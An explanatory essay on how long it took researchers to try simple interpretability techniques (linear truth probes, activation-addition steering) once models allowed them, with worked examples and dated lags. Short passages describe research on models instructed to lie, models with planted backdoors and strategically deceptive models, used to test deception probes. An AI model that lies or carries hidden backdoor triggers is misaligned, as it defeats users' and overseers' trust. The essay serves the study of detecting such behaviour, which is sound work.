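# Discovery lags for simple alignment techniques that were cheap to try

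## What a discovery lag is and how to date one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers study the insides of language models, the programs behind chatbots. They record the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and look for patterns in them that match something a person would recognise, such as the mood of a sentence or whether a statement is true.

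A linear probe estimates a property by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. Activation steering changes a model's output by adding a fixed list of numbers to that state while the model runs. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), from 2022, looks for a pattern in the state that separates true statements from false ones, without anyone labelling them. Given a small model and a set of texts, each of these three methods takes minutes to run.

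A discovery lag is the time between the date when somebody could first have tried a technique successfully and the date when somebody did try it. The parts of these techniques are much older than the techniques themselves. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces one part to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the lists of numbers a network had learned for words, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Ten years later, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) got its steering vectors from a very similar subtraction, applied to whole prompts inside a larger network. Part of that gap was unavoidable, because the language models of 2013 could hardly write a coherent paragraph and there was little to steer. The discovery lag is the part that remains after capable models arrived.

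### What a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network processes the vector at each position. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the probability of that token.

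The numbers at any one layer are the model's activations for that input. GPT-2-XL, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used, has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 480 lists of 1,600 numbers, or 768,000 numbers. A researcher can save them all from a single run, but they come without labels. Recording them requires the model's weights, and someone who uses a model only through a company's website sees only the text.

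### Properties as directions

A list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, just as a list of three numbers is a point in a room. A direction in that space is a fixed vector, and we can measure how far along it any point lies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If a layer's activations for some input lie far along a "furriness" direction, then the model represents the input at that layer as strongly involving fur.

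If h is the activations and d is a direction of length one, the projection of h onto d, written h · d, is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A probe computes this projection. With three dimensions instead of 1,600, h = (2, 1, −1) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) give a projection of 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Steering adds a multiple of d to h. Adding three times d gives (3.8, 3.4, −1) and raises the projection to 5. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that for a property to lie along d, the projection must move steadily in one direction as the property becomes more strongly present in the input.

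The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks store properties as directions in their activations. The strong form, that every property a network uses has a direction, is false on present evidence. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including models that place the days of the week on a circle and models that place numbers on a spiral when adding. Many experiments support the weak form, that some properties have directions, for sentiment, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. But Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed property was not one of the "some". They prefer to tie each claim to a specific model, layer, property and set of test data. A property then counts as linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, predicts it on those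 data with an average error below a stated tolerance.

This matters because the same method can look like a success or a failure depending on how the researcher tests it. Word vectors from a system called GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a 2023 experiment that the survey describes, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy at telling white stones from black, but 99% at telling "my stone" from "your stone". Anyone who had tried only white and black would have concluded, on plausible evidence, that the model did not store the board linearly.

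Lee and colleagues also separate two questions that the literature tends to conflate: whether a property is readable from the activations, and whether the model uses that information to produce its output. A probe can show only that the property is readable. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

Early researchers had little theory to guide them. The existing mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only a model's last layer, where the comparison with stored token vectors favours it. Experiments, however, keep finding the clearest directions in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues consider this an open problem. In 2019, the only way to find out whether a language model had a direction for truth would have been to run an experiment.

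### Dating a lag

A discovery lag is the time from the date the last precondition for trying a technique was in place to the date of the first trial. A precondition is something the trial needs: a known method, a capable enough model with accessible internals, and usable tools and data.

The date of the first trial is on record, but the start of the lag is partly conjecture because nobody ran the experiment then. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg faced this difficulty in *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), a study of Lederberg's own work. They call a discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods of the time, understood it, and appreciated its implications. Their case is the 1946 finding by Lederberg and Edward Tatum that bacteria exchange genes in a form of sex. Lederberg had the result early in May, having arrived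 in Tatum's laboratory only in March. Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, when a researcher named Browning used drug resistance to mark bacterial strains, much as the later experiment used nutritional needs.

That makes a lag of 38 years, but the figure is less certain than it looks. Browning worked on a different organism and reported a negative result. With the techniques of 1946, only 5% of strains of the bacterium *E. coli* show the effect, so a biologist who had tried in 1908 would quite probably have picked the wrong strain and given up. The lag is about a decade if we count from the 1930s, when geneticists would certainly have understood the finding. It is two years if we count from 1944, when Avery, MacLeod and McCarty identified DNA as the substance that transforms one bacterial strain into another, which made the question look important.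 But biologists could run the trial without thinking the question important, so 1944 seems to mark only when they gained a motive to run it.

The end date also depends on what counts as the same technique, the same purpose and a first trial. Suppose, as an invented example, that an alignment group publishes a way to catch false answers in 2024. It averages a language model's activations over correct answers, subtracts the average over wrong ones, and scores each new answer by its projection onto the difference. The first freely available model good enough for this method came out in 2020. In 2018, speech engineers had trained a linear classifier on a speech recogniser's activations to flag misheard words. In 2021, a student tried the averaging method on forty questions, found nothing and said so in a blog post. In 2022, a company used the method to decide when a customer-service program should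 hand over to a person.

| What counts as the first trial | Date | Lag from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A published success, aimed at alignment | 2024 | 4 years |
| A success with any purpose | 2022 | 2 years |
| Any recorded attempt, failures included | 2021 | 1 year |
| Any linear read-out of errors, in any network | 2018 | None: the trial came before the model |

Which row to use depends on what the reader wants to know. Four years is how long alignment research went without a useful tool. The student's case matters most for judging whether the idea was missing, because the student had it within a year and lacked only a larger set of questions.

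A workable rule has to fix these choices before anyone looks at the dates. Two techniques count as the same if they perform the same calculation on a language model's activations. Work on images, speech or single-word vectors counts as a precursor. The technique must have been used for alignment, and the earliest use for any other purpose is noted alongside. The first trial is the first dated record of an attempt, successful or not, and the first success gets its own date if it came later. A model counts as available from the day outsiders could download it. If the records only narrow a date to a range, the lag is also given as a range.

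Even so, measured lags will tend to be longer than the true ones, because people seldom write up a failed experiment that took only an afternoon. The starting date is easier to establish in alignment than in bacteriology, because the old models still exist. Anyone can load a model from 2019 and check whether a later technique would have worked on it.

### Four explanations

A lag may have any of four explanations, or a mixture of them:

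- Nobody had the idea of putting the available parts together.
- Too few people were working in the area, for too few hours, to get round to it.
- Capable people were there but spent their attention elsewhere, sometimes because they expected the trial to fail.
- Something the trial needed was still missing, so that the lag is shorter than it seems or does not exist.

Release and publication dates are strong evidence of whether a precondition was missing, but they do not fully settle the question, because researchers can create some preconditions themselves. Outsiders cannot obtain a model's activations, however hard they work, if the company keeps its weights secret. But when the only obstacle is a lack of convenient software for recording activations, researchers could remove it with a few weeks of work.

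The other explanations are harder to tell apart, because the record contains no trial whether people lacked the idea, lacked the hours or had their attention on the wrong things. A shortage of hours is plausible in alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a guess of about 300 researchers in the field, against 100,000 working on machine learning capabilities. But Zuckerman and Lederberg describe delays in fields where hours were plentiful. The chemist Linus Pauling said that he could have found the alpha helix, a basic structure of proteins, eleven years before he did, "after a few hours of work". He was busy with problems that seemed more important and more feasible. Bacteriology had a whole profession at work, but bacteriologists had learned to treat any report of variation in bacteria as a sign of a contaminated culture, and they avoided such experiments as disreputable.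 Even Martinus Beijerinck, who rejected much of that dogma and had developed forerunners of the necessary methods, assumed that bacteria only divide. Doubling the number of bacteriologists with the same training might not have shortened the delay.

The people who finally ran the trial had little to lose if it failed. Lederberg was a medical student with no thesis at stake, and Tatum had enough other projects running to risk a little time on an experiment that would probably fail. So when adding research hours, it matters who works them as well as how many there are.

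The recent history of the linear representation hypothesis is ambiguous in this way. Lee and colleagues counted the new papers that use the phrase and found 2 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They credit the rise to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues that stated the claim for neural networks in general. One could date the idea to 2022, or equally say that it had been in print since 2013 and gained attention in 2022. The count doesn't settle the question because it includes only papers that use the phrase, and earlier researchers had used linear methods without it.

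### Why it matters whether hours or ideas were short

Alignment research is labour-limited if doubling researcher hours would about halve the wait for a result, and insight-limited if it waits for ideas that more hours of ordinary work would not reliably produce. The distinction matters in practice now that AI systems can supply some of those hours. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI labour could greatly accelerate the building of more capable AI while the work of making it safe stays "bottlenecked on slow, scarce humans". AI labour can relieve that bottleneck if safety work is labour-limited, but if it is insight-limited, AI systems may run many experiments without trying the important one.

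Some researchers lean towards effort as the limit. The news site Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". But he counts international coordination as effort, as well as research, so his remark only weakly supports the narrower claim about researcher hours.

A long lag for a technique that an extra researcher could have tested in an afternoon suggests that labour was the limit, but the lag may also reflect how hard it was to think of the experiment. Countless experiments on a language model take only an afternoon, and most of them lead nowhere, so knowing which to pick may be the whole of the insight. How much this weakens the evidence for a labour limit depends on how easily a researcher can recognise a success. If a program can score the results, a large supply of labour can try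 everything, and the choice of experiment matters less.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may reasonably disagree about it. Checking whether a probe separates a list of true statements from a list of false ones is a crisp task, but it is much fuzzier to judge whether the direction it found represents truth or only something that correlated with truth in that list. Bowkis and colleagues also count choosing which research directions deserve resources among the fuzzy tasks that people supervise badly, and this is the choice at issue in a discovery lag.

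The evidence so far on machine labour comes mostly from crisp problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that its results cover problems measurable with benchmarks or automated audits and may not carry over to open-ended research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites interviews in which machine-learning researchers expected AI to automate implementing experiments before coming up with hypotheses. If those researchers are right, the first large supply of machine hours will shorten lags of the Pauling kind, where someone already sees what to try but is busy with other things. It will help much less where nobody has thought of the question.

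*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers will hold it back even as AI improves. If that is right, neither more hours nor better ideas would help much until organisations could use them.

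## Linear probes, from grammar to truth and deception

Linear probes are the oldest of the three methods and have the most complete record. Researchers trained them to detect grammar inside language models years before anyone trained them to detect truth or lying. The calculation hardly changed from one purpose to the next, so each purpose has its own discovery lag.

### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. She collects a few thousand statements of both kinds, runs each one through the model, and saves the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token. She labels each h with 1 if its statement was true and 0 if it was false. Then she fits the probe, a formula that turns h into a probability that the statement is true:

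p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The sigmoid turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. For example, z = 0 gives 0.5, z = 2 gives 0.88 and z = −2 gives 0.12. Fitting starts with w and b at zero, so every statement gets p = 0.5, and then adjusts them in small steps to raise the probability of the correct labels. The model stays fixed.

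In an invented example, a layer is two numbers wide. Two true statements have activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (1, 2). With long training on these four points, w approaches the direction (1, −1), so we can use w = (2, −2) and b = 0. For the first true statement, w · h = 4 − 2 = 2, and p = 0.88. The second true statement also gives 2, and both false ones give −2, or p = 0.12, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

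The real test is on statements that played no part in the fit:

| New statement | Activations | w · h + b | p | Verdict at p > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2.5, 1.0) | 3.0 | 0.95 | Right |
| True | (1.8, 2.0) | −0.4 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| False | (0.5, 1.2) | −1.4 | 0.20 | Right |
| False | (1.0, 1.6) | −1.2 | 0.23 | Right |

The held-out accuracy is 75%. Accuracy on the training statements means little by itself, because a probe with 1,600 weights can usually fit any labels on a thousand statements, even random ones.

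### What a high score leaves open

A high held-out score leaves open whether the model uses the property at all. The probe may also have learned to do the task itself, from activations that contain little more than the information needed to do it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can do by memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to tag each word of a standard English corpus with one of 45 parts of speech. A probe could do well at this by memorising that "dog" is usually a noun. So they built a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy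 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gains only a tenth of a point on the real task and is far better at memorising arbitrary labels, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. The control also helps in comparing models. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained one, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained layer and 31.4 for ELMo's, which suggests that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on the identity of the words.

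Some researchers have criticized control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a different kind of probe that scored 74% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper disputes the assumption that a control score depends on the probe alone. This seems right to me as far as it goes, because a model's activations do encode the identity of each word, and the random tags depend only on that identity.

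Random labels also detect only one kind of shortcut. A probe trained on sentences about cities might respond to whether the city and the country often appear together. That is a real regularity that the model has learned, so a control task would not expose it. Researchers can sometimes design a control for a shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning help it when copied into another run. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat the controls. For truth probes, the equivalent is to test on sentences where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

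### Grammar

The standard reference for linear probes is Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these probes to thermometers placed along it. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. They credit Montavon and colleagues (2011) with a similar starting point. They also briefly note that the labels need not be the ones the network was trained on, and pose the general question, "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?"

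In language research, according to Hewitt and Liang, Köhn and a group led by Gupta used linear classifiers in 2015 to read properties such as part of speech, gender and tense from single-word vectors. In 2016, Shi and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues independently applied linear probes to the inner layers of language networks, the same year Alain and Bengio did so for image networks. Shi and colleagues tested whether a translation network had learned the syntax of the source language. Adi and colleagues, and later Conneau and colleagues (2018), probed the vectors that networks compute for whole sentences, looking for simple properties such as the sentence's length and which words it contained.

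There was almost no lag in probing for grammar. The word vectors that Köhn and contemporaries probed dated from 2013 and 2014. By 2018 there was no lag at all, since the paper that introduced ELMo also reported how well each layer predicted parts of speech. It helped that labeled data already existed. The Penn Treebank, which Hewitt and Liang used, dates from 1993, and the people building language models came from a field that had spent decades tagging text.

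### Truth

No such stock of labels existed for truth. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) came fairly close to probing for truth. It trained probes for geographic facts, such as which countries share a border, and checked them with control tasks. But its labels described places rather than sentences, so they couldn't be used to train a truth probe. A truth probe trained with labels appeared in December 2022, as a comparison in the paper that introduced CCS.

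*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which went online on 26 April 2023, is the first paper here devoted entirely to supervised truth detection. Azaria and Mitchell found no suitable set of true and false sentences on several unrelated topics, so they made their own. For most topics, they took a table, such as the chemical elements with their properties, and wrote a true sentence from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), then made a false one using a value from another row. For general science, they asked ChatGPT for facts and their opposites, and two people checked the results. This gave 6,084 sentences on six topics.

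They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning which cities are in which countries. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it is not strictly a linear probe. On OPT-6.7b, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, it averaged 71% accuracy at its best layer. On LLaMA-2-7B, a newer model of about the same size, it averaged 83%. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and then asking it directly gave about 54%, barely above chance.

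Azaria and Mitchell also ran a check much like a control task, in which they shuffled the true and false labels. The classifier then reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not simply memorising. They wanted to use it as a filter that flags a model's own false statements, but on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, its accuracy was only between 56% and 64%, or up to 71% after they adjusted the cut-off. On this evidence, the filter would have missed many false statements.

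The paper's title overstates the result, because the experiment tested whether a classifier could detect false statements, and a statement can be false without anyone lying. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that the classifier failed on statements containing the word "not". A truth detector should handle negation, so this failure suggests that the classifier may have been detecting familiar pairings of words instead.

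Marks and Tegmark addressed this objection in *The Geometry of Truth* (October 2023). They wrote simple statements about cities, about which of two numbers is larger, and about the meanings of Spanish words, along with negated versions of the city and Spanish sets. They then trained linear probes on one set and tested them on the others. The negated statements help separate truth from likelihood. For example, LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" as the likeliest country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gives it is +0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. A probe that only detected likely text should therefore fail on the negations, and when Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on likely and unlikely text, it did worse than chance on sets like these. Their truth probes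 generalised much better, especially after training on statements together with their opposites.

They also tried a simpler way to get the direction, which was to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. In the two-number example above, the true average is (2.5, 1.5) and the false average is (0.5, 1.5), so the difference is (2, 0). The fitted probe pointed along (1, −1). If the model stores truth along the first coordinate and an unrelated property along (1, 1), the fitted probe has tilted away from the truth direction to cancel out the unrelated property. The tilt helps it classify those four points but makes it a less accurate estimate of the truth direction. With a standard correction for how the activations vary, the averaging method becomes linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

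To see which probe's direction the model uses, Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's true-or-false answers shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse. On LLaMA-2-13B, with directions learned from statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish translations, the fitted probe scored 0.13 on false statements and 0.19 on true ones. The difference of averages scored 0.77 and 0.90. The two probes classified the translation statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not show which direction the model used more.

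The causal test can also mislead. A direction learned by averaging over likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on it, although that direction did not generally distinguish true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because true translations are also likely ones. They also accept that their simple statements cannot separate truth from what is "commonly believed". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) raised further doubt when it applied Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to reworked versions of statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

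### Would earlier models have sufficed?

The start of the truth lag depends on when a model first became good enough. Marks and Tegmark offer the most direct evidence, because they compared three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements about which number is larger clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Both kinds lined up along a common direction only in the 70-billion model. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons scored over 95% on statements about Spanish translations with every fitting method Marks and Tegmark used.

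Taken at face value, this means that a truth direction general enough to carry over from arithmetic to Spanish needs a model with somewhere between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models of that size were available before LLaMA-2, such as Meta's 13-billion-parameter OPT from May 2022. But all three LLaMA-2 models came out together in July 2023, with much the same training, so comparing them isolates the effect of size and gives little evidence about the effect of age. Azaria and Mitchell compared an older and a newer model of roughly the same size, and the newer one did 12 points better. An OPT model with 13 billion parameters may therefore have fallen short of a LLaMA-2 model of the same size.

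A cruder success was possible by May 2022, when OPT-6.7b was released, since Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 71% accuracy on that model. As a baseline, they trained the same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, a Google model from 2018, and it averaged 54%. A researcher who had tried this in 2018 would probably have found nothing and moved on.

The models in between are harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November 2019, and the research group EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June 2021. GPT-J is close enough in size to OPT-6.7b that I would expect a similar result, but I don't know what to expect from GPT-2-XL. Theory gives some reason for optimism about small models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements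 tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. The model developed a linear separation of true from false because identifying the kind of text helped it predict the next token. But it memorised individual facts first and separated true from false only after much longer training. An early model could therefore have memorised many facts without developing a truth direction for a probe to find.

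### Lying and deception

A model that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying. To study lying, a researcher needs a model that can give the right answer and, on known occasions, gives the wrong one anyway. The easiest way to get one is to instruct a model to lie. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (November 2023) told a chat model to answer true-or-false questions dishonestly and used probes, among other tools, to find where in the network the dishonesty arose. It appeared four months after the release of LLaMA-2. The project began in ARENA, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment engineering, which is some evidence that by then the work did not need rare expertise.

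Instructed lying is an easy test because the probe can pick up the instruction in the prompt. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models with planted backdoors, which behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed in 2025 with strategic deception, where a model misleads someone in pursuit of a goal. In both cases the probe was the easy part, but testing it required a model that deceived on cue and a record of when it did so. The lag should be counted from when these were available, because counting from 2016, when the probing method was ready, would mostly measure how long it took to build the models.

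### Othello-GPT

In most of these cases, the first serious attempt at least partly worked. The exception is the Othello model, where a competent group tried linear probes and reported that they failed.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT in 2022 to predict legal next moves in random games of Othello. To test whether the model kept track of the board, they trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for non-linear probes with one hidden layer. They also edited the activations until the non-linear probes' output matched a different board, and the model then made moves that were legal on the new board.

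In March 2023, Neel Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that the model did store the board along directions in its activations. The model plays both sides, and it records whether each stone belongs to the player about to move. If a square's projection onto some direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", a black stone gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Over all turns, black and white stones both average zero, so a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, can't tell them apart. Linear probes therefore did much better once Nanda relabelled the stones as "mine" and "theirs". He could also flip a stone by reversing the activations along that direction, and the model played legal moves for the altered board. He calls this the weakest part of his results, because he checked only individual cases and the method needed some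 adjustment. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg turned the work into a full paper that September, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Wattenberg had also co-written the original study.

Nanda estimates that the core work took about 20 hours over two and a half days, and the write-up took much longer. The idea of relabelling can be stated in one sentence, but it came out of ordinary investigation, which took up most of the 20 hours. He was tracing which parts of the network affected its moves when he noticed neurons that fired on every other turn. One of them responded to a white stone on one square and a black stone on another during odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse during even-numbered moves. It was easy to get from that pattern to the relabelling.

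But Nanda also had a reason to look, because he already believed that networks store properties as directions, and the original methods seemed to him suspiciously powerful for the task. Other researchers were divided. He reports that Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had predicted a hidden linear representation, while Wattenberg thought it was truly non-linear. Someone with Nanda's experience and convictions also gets more done in twenty hours than a newcomer would.

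Systematic trial and error could quite possibly have led to this discovery without the idea of taking the player's point of view. Nanda found that a probe trained only on odd-numbered moves, with the original black and white labels, is almost perfect. A researcher who routinely split the data in every obvious way and refitted the probe on each part would have found this too. Each fit takes little compute, and a program can score it. But the list of possible splits has no natural end, and someone has to think that a published negative result is worth retesting.

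### The lags by purpose

The lags in the table run from the model's release to the first recorded trial, whether or not it succeeded. The Othello lag instead runs to the first success with linear probes, because Li and colleagues tried them as soon as they had the model.

| Purpose | Model available | Trial | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | ELMo, 2018 | 2018, in the same paper | None |
| Truth, if OPT-6.7b was the first adequate model | May 2022 | December 2022 | 7 months |
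| Truth, if GPT-J would have worked | June 2021 | December 2022 | 18 months |
| Truth, if GPT-2-XL would have worked | November 2019 | December 2022 | 37 months |
| Instructed lying | LLaMA-2, July 2023 | November 2023 | 4 months |
| The Othello board | October 2022 | March 2023 | 5 months |

The table has no row for backdoors or strategic deception because their discovery lags start when someone makes a suitable deceptive model, and a model's release date is a poor guide to when that happened.

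The first truth probes came six years after Alain and Bengio's paper, but for much of that time they were unlikely to have worked on any open model. That leaves between seven months and three years to explain. A lack of data explains little of this delay, since anyone with a table of cities and a short script could have made most of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences in 2019. The range is wide because it is unclear how well the probes would have worked on older models. This would be easy to test, since GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and the 6,084 sentences can all still be downloaded.

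## Steering with difference vectors

Probes only read a model's activations, whereas steering changes them. One way to get a steering vector with little compute is to run the model on two contrasting prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. The alignment researcher Alex Turner and a small team did this with GPT-2-XL and posted the results online in May 2023. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) set out the method formally that August. Later versions of the paper are titled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

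This lag is easier to date than the one for truth probes. The method works on GPT-2-XL, which was released in November 2019, so a good enough model existed by then.

### How activation addition works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". If one has fewer tokens, pad it with spaces.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the activations just before a chosen layer l. Call them h₊ and h₋.
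3. Subtract h₋ from h₊ and multiply the difference by a coefficient c, which sets the strength.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer l, add the result to the activations h at that point, and let the model carry on.

The steered activations are therefore

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

In an invented example, a layer has three activations, and the third is 9 for every input. "Love" gives h₊ = (3, 1, 9) and "Hate" gives h₋ = (1, 2, 9), so the difference is (2, −1, 0). With c = 5, the researcher adds (10, −5, 0). If the user's prompt gives h = (−4, 3, 9), the steered activations are (6, −2, 9). Adding 5h₊ without subtracting "Hate" would give (11, 8, 54), and the third number, which has nothing to do with love, would be much larger than the other two.

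This is a plausible reason for using a pair of prompts, but there is little evidence that pairs work better. Turner and colleagues show an example in which "Love" alone left GPT-2-XL as hostile as before. A reader of the original post compared "Love" with "Love" minus "Hate" in a blind test. The reader judged the single prompt more loving in 15 trials and the pair more loving in 12, and found the two equally coherent. Turner replied that pairs had worked better in early testing, but he had no experiment to cite.

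A prompt has several tokens, so h₊ − h₋ is a list of vectors, one for each position. The team aligned this list with the start of the user's prompt. Adding it later in the prompt had a stronger effect, but adding it at the end made the output ungrammatical. For example, the most likely next words after "I went up to my friend and said" became "party" and "ceremony".

The researcher has to choose l and c by trial and error. Turner and colleagues typically used coefficients between 3 and 15, and found that settings carried over fairly well between similar tasks. The "Love" vector worked best at layer 6 of 48, while a more abstract vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. The method doesn't need the backward pass that training uses to work out how to change each number in the model, so any machine that can run the model can also steer it.

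### Results on GPT-2-XL

The best-known example adds "Love" minus "Hate" before layer 6 with c = 5. Given "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Other pairs changed a topic or a fact. With "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", the model wrote that people go to the Vatican to see the tower.

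Because striking completions are easy to pick out, Turner and colleagues also measured the effect of a wedding vector, "weddings" minus a blank space, over many texts. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding words. The vector improved the model's predictions more when a document contained more wedding words, and hardly changed predictions for unrelated documents. They also generated 200 completions of one prompt for each layer where they could add the vector. At the best layer, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector made almost no difference to the model's answers on 29,774 general-knowledge sentences.

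To test whether the vector merely acted like an extra word in the prompt, the team compared it with putting "weddings" in front of each sentence. The vector lowered perplexity on wedding sentences to 0.875 of its normal value and left it at 0.994 on unrelated ones. The extra word gave 0.890 and 1.132, so it helped about as much on wedding sentences but made the model noticeably worse on unrelated ones. Nobody would write a prompt that way in practice, but the comparison shows that the two interventions differ.

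Another worry was that any large disturbance might change the text in ways that look meaningful. At the strength that worked, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. When the team added random vectors of that length, the text changed but stayed about as coherent as usual. Over dozens of prompts, the anger vector shifted the model's next-word probabilities less than a random vector did, yet it made the completions angrier. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction.

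The team also tested whether the steering effect depended on the model's own computation. They took the vectors that GPT-2-XL looks up for "Anger" and "Calm" before its first layer, and added their difference at layer 20. The completions were no angrier than normal. Vectors from just before layer 2 had some effect, and more when the team scaled them up to normal size, but less than vectors from layer 20. Much of the effect therefore comes from what the layers compute about a word, which the word-vector arithmetic of 2013 could not have provided.

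The evidence that steering does little harm comes mainly from the wedding vector at c = 1. In a separate test at layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage the model's predictions, and the team acknowledged that some of its more striking demonstrations had probably damaged them too.

### Failures and selection

Several vectors did not work. The team could not make GPT-2-XL speak French. When it tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase, the model produced gibberish about dying. Small changes in wording mattered a lot. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked well, while "anger" minus "calm" had little effect even though the vector was just as long.

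The right strength was equally hard to predict. The anger vector still gave readable text at c = 2,000, but a wedding vector made from two full sentences wrecked the output at c = 100. GPT-2-XL rescales its activations before each step, so once a vector dominates, making it larger changes little. This partly explains the difference, but not why the wedding vector failed. A reader suggested that "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" mean almost the same thing to a model, since only someone preoccupied with weddings would bother to deny it. Subtracting one from the other would then give an unnatural vector.

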